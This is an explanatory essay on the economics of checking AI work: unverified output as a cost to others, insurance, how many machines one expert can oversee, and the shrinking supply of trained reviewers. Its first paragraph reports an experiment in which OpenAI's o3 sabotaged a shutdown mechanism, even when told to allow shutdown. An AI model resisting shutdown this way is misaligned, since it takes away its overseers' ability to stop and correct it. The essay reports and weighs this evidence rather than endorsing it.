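Their pessimism also comes from assuming that alignment decays whenever AI can do more than people can verify. With no human oversight, it would decay to zero. The paper cites experiments in which models acted against their users' wishes. In one, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. These experiments are evidence that models can misbehave, but not that they misbehave more as human verification falls behind.

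### When other people pay for the errors

A firm that pays only part of the cost of its errors will review too little. Suppose an output has a 4% chance of containing a $10,000 error, and the firm would bear a fifth of the loss and its customers the rest. A review costs $86 and prevents $280 of losses on average, so it is worth doing. But the firm would save only $56, so it skips the review.

Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality because the output looks useful when it arrives. In their model, the harm equals the amount of AI labour multiplied by the share that nobody verifies and by the degree of misalignment. Firms also underinvest in checking because a firm that develops a better test or discovers a new kind of failure pays the whole cost, while its competitors can learn from the result.

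Firms clearly use unreviewed output, but nobody knows how much this harms others. The paper cites earlier failures such as the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading helped drive buyers out of US stock markets within minutes, and Zillow's home-buying business, which overpaid for houses because it relied on an algorithm. These cases show that automated systems can fail suddenly, but they predate today's AI agents, and Zillow itself bore much of the loss in its case.

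Liability rules could make the firm in the example pay the full $10,000, and it would then choose to review. Insurance could turn the risk into a known price. Catalini and colleagues agree, and expect firms to compete on their ability to guarantee AI's work as well as produce it. They cite ElevenLabs, which launched an insured AI voice agent in February 2026 after it passed a certification that included simulated attacks.

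Insurance can reduce the need for review, but insurers must still know how often the AI fails, and independent checks are the best way to find out. Insurers also face a difficulty when firms share a model. If 1,000 insured firms each have an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, the insurer can expect about 10 claims and will almost never get more than 20. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer may have no claims for decades and then 1,000 in one year.

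### How many cases one expert can oversee

A different line of research covers how firms should divide work among people with different levels of knowledge. In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, workers solve the common problems and pass the rest to experts, so that the firm doesn't use expensive expertise on routine work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, calls this "management by exception" and adds AI to the model.

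In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) consider firms in which machines try every problem first and refer their failures to people. If a referral takes a person as long as a new problem would, one person can support 1/(1 − w) machines, where w is the AI's success rate. But the model assumes everyone can see when the AI has failed. The last column of the table adds a human review of every output, which takes 27% of the time needed to do the task, as in GDPval.

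| AI's success rate | Machines per person if failures are obvious | Machines per person if people review everything |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 20 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.6 |

Whether a person can oversee 3 machines or 100 therefore depends less on the AI's success rate than on whether failures announce themselves.

Ide and Talamàs also show that better AI can raise wages while reducing the number of problems that need people. When computing is plentiful, the wage in their model equals the chance that a person can solve a problem the AI couldn't. Suppose the AI solves 60 problems out of 100, and people solve 20 of the 40 it refers to them. The wage is 0.5. If the AI learns to solve 10 of the problems that people had been failing to solve, people solve 20 of the remaining 30, and the wage rises to 0.67. If it instead learns to solve 10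 that people could solve, they solve only 10 of the remaining 30, and the wage falls to 0.33. An improvement in AI can include problems of both kinds. All people in the model have the same knowledge, so it can't be used to predict whether firms will hire juniors or seniors.

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026) make that prediction in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, and they include the cost of checking. In their main case, AI does the easier tasks, and workers check every output and redo the wrong ones. Workers must know enough to judge whatever the AI does. They still do the harder tasks themselves and consult experts on any that are beyond their knowledge.

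The table applies the paper's formulas to a firm with 100 tasks per period. In one of the paper's numerical examples, checking takes 40% as long as doing a task by hand, redoing a wrong output takes 80%, and a consultation takes 50%. The AI's 30% error rate is an added assumption.

| Share of tasks AI does | Workers | Hardest task a worker can do (0 to 100) | Experts | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
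| None | 100 | 41 | 30 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 86 | 47 | 26 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 78 | 60 | 20 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 68 | 90 | 5 | 13.5 |

The firm hires fewer workers but needs them to know more. Even when AI does 90% of the tasks, the firm keeps 68 workers, who spend just over half their time checking and about a third redoing wrong outputs. The number of workers per expert falls slightly at first, because AI replaces workers faster than experts. It then rises steeply as the more knowledgeable workers stop needing help.

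If AI helps workers with problems beyond their knowledge and experts check the results, the prediction for juniors reverses and the firm can hire less knowledgeable workers. The same happens if AI answers workers' questions in place of an expert, or helps experts answer faster. In all three arrangements, better AI at first reduces the number of workers each expert can support and later increases it. A firm that cuts its senior staff as soon as it adopts AI may therefore run short of reviewers.

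Xu and colleagues assume that the checkers catch every error, but the participants in the agent study accepted 46% of wrong answers. Xu and colleagues also assume that a firm can always find workers with exactly the knowledge it wants, which may not be true for long if firms stop training juniors.

### Where future reviewers will come from

People learn to judge work by doing it, so automating junior tasks shrinks the future supply of reviewers. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In their simplified model, experience grows with the time people spend on ordinary work or simulated practice, and fades at a constant rate. If that time halves, experience eventually halves too, and verification costs twice as much at the same wage.

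The decline would be slow. If experience fades at an illustrative 5% a year, it would be about 20% lower after ten years, and verification would cost about 25% more. By then, AI may need much less human review, or review may have become the scarcest skill in the economy.

The result also depends on wages. An extension of the paper's model allows experts' wages to rise faster than their experience. In that case, the same formula implies that a loss of experience would make verification cheaper. The core model takes wages as given, but in practice a shortage of good reviewers would probably raise their wages.

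The equation for experience does not count time spent reviewing, although the paper recommends training juniors through supervised review. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) argues that AI can also ease the shortage by training experts faster, letting beginners practise on simulated cases and gain years of experience in months. No data supports that claim yet. Current experts' corrections, meanwhile, become training data that helps AI replace them.

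*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that automation can harm training even if it eliminates no junior jobs. In the model, beginners acquire the skill of the expert they work for. Suppose a top expert with a skill of 10 employs ten beginners. After automation, the expert needs only six, and the other four go to an expert with a skill of 5. All ten still have jobs, but the average skill of the next generation falls from 10 to 8. Beginners would gain from staying with the better expert, but they can't accept a wage below zero or borrow against skills they don't yet have.

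Automation could also increase the number of good training places. If it saved the top expert enough time to run two projects with six beginners each, twelve beginners would learn from that expert instead of ten. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits a loss of good training places better, but says there is little direct evidence on where the affected beginners go.

The evidence on junior employment is mixed. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors that found a 16% relative fall in US employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) attributes the gap in recent payroll data mainly to lower hiring, and notes that it is largest where people mostly use AI to automate work. Xu and colleagues cite another study that found firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% to 10% within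 six quarters and left senior employment largely unchanged. Both findings fit Xu and colleagues' prediction for firms that automate junior work.

Other explanations are possible. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reviews research in which the link between AI and junior hiring weakens after accounting for remote work, which is common in the same occupations. A study of 110 economies found fewer job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI, but the fall was not significantly larger for juniors than for seniors.

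Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. Each manager considered a lasting need for extra capacity, for either standardised tasks or tasks that required judgement. For the tasks that required judgement, managers were 0.54 points less willing on a five-point scale to use AI instead of hiring a junior, and they rated human oversight as slightly more important, by 0.15 points. Before the experiment, managers said they expected AI to reduce hiring of juniors over the next two years and, to a lesser extent, hiring of experienced staff. The researchers had predicted that demand for experienced staff would rise. Managers reported intentions rather than hiring decisions, but nothing in their answers suggests that firms expect to need many more senior reviewers.

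Firms could also change what juniors do. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a call-centre career in which someone starts as a first-tier voice agent, then handles escalated cases, evaluates quality, designs the AI's conversations and finally supervises operations. Beginners would learn from the AI's output instead of routine calls. The paper leaves open whether firms will invest in such careers or hire fewer people.

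Another option, which *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* takes from aviation and nuclear control, is to keep some steps manual so that people can practise. The bottleneck formula gives a rough estimate of how much this reduces the gain from AI. If review takes a quarter of the original time, reserving 5% of the work for people lowers the largest possible gain from 4 to about 3.5. If review takes only a tenth, reserving the same share lowers it from 10 to about 6.9, so the reduction grows as review gets faster.
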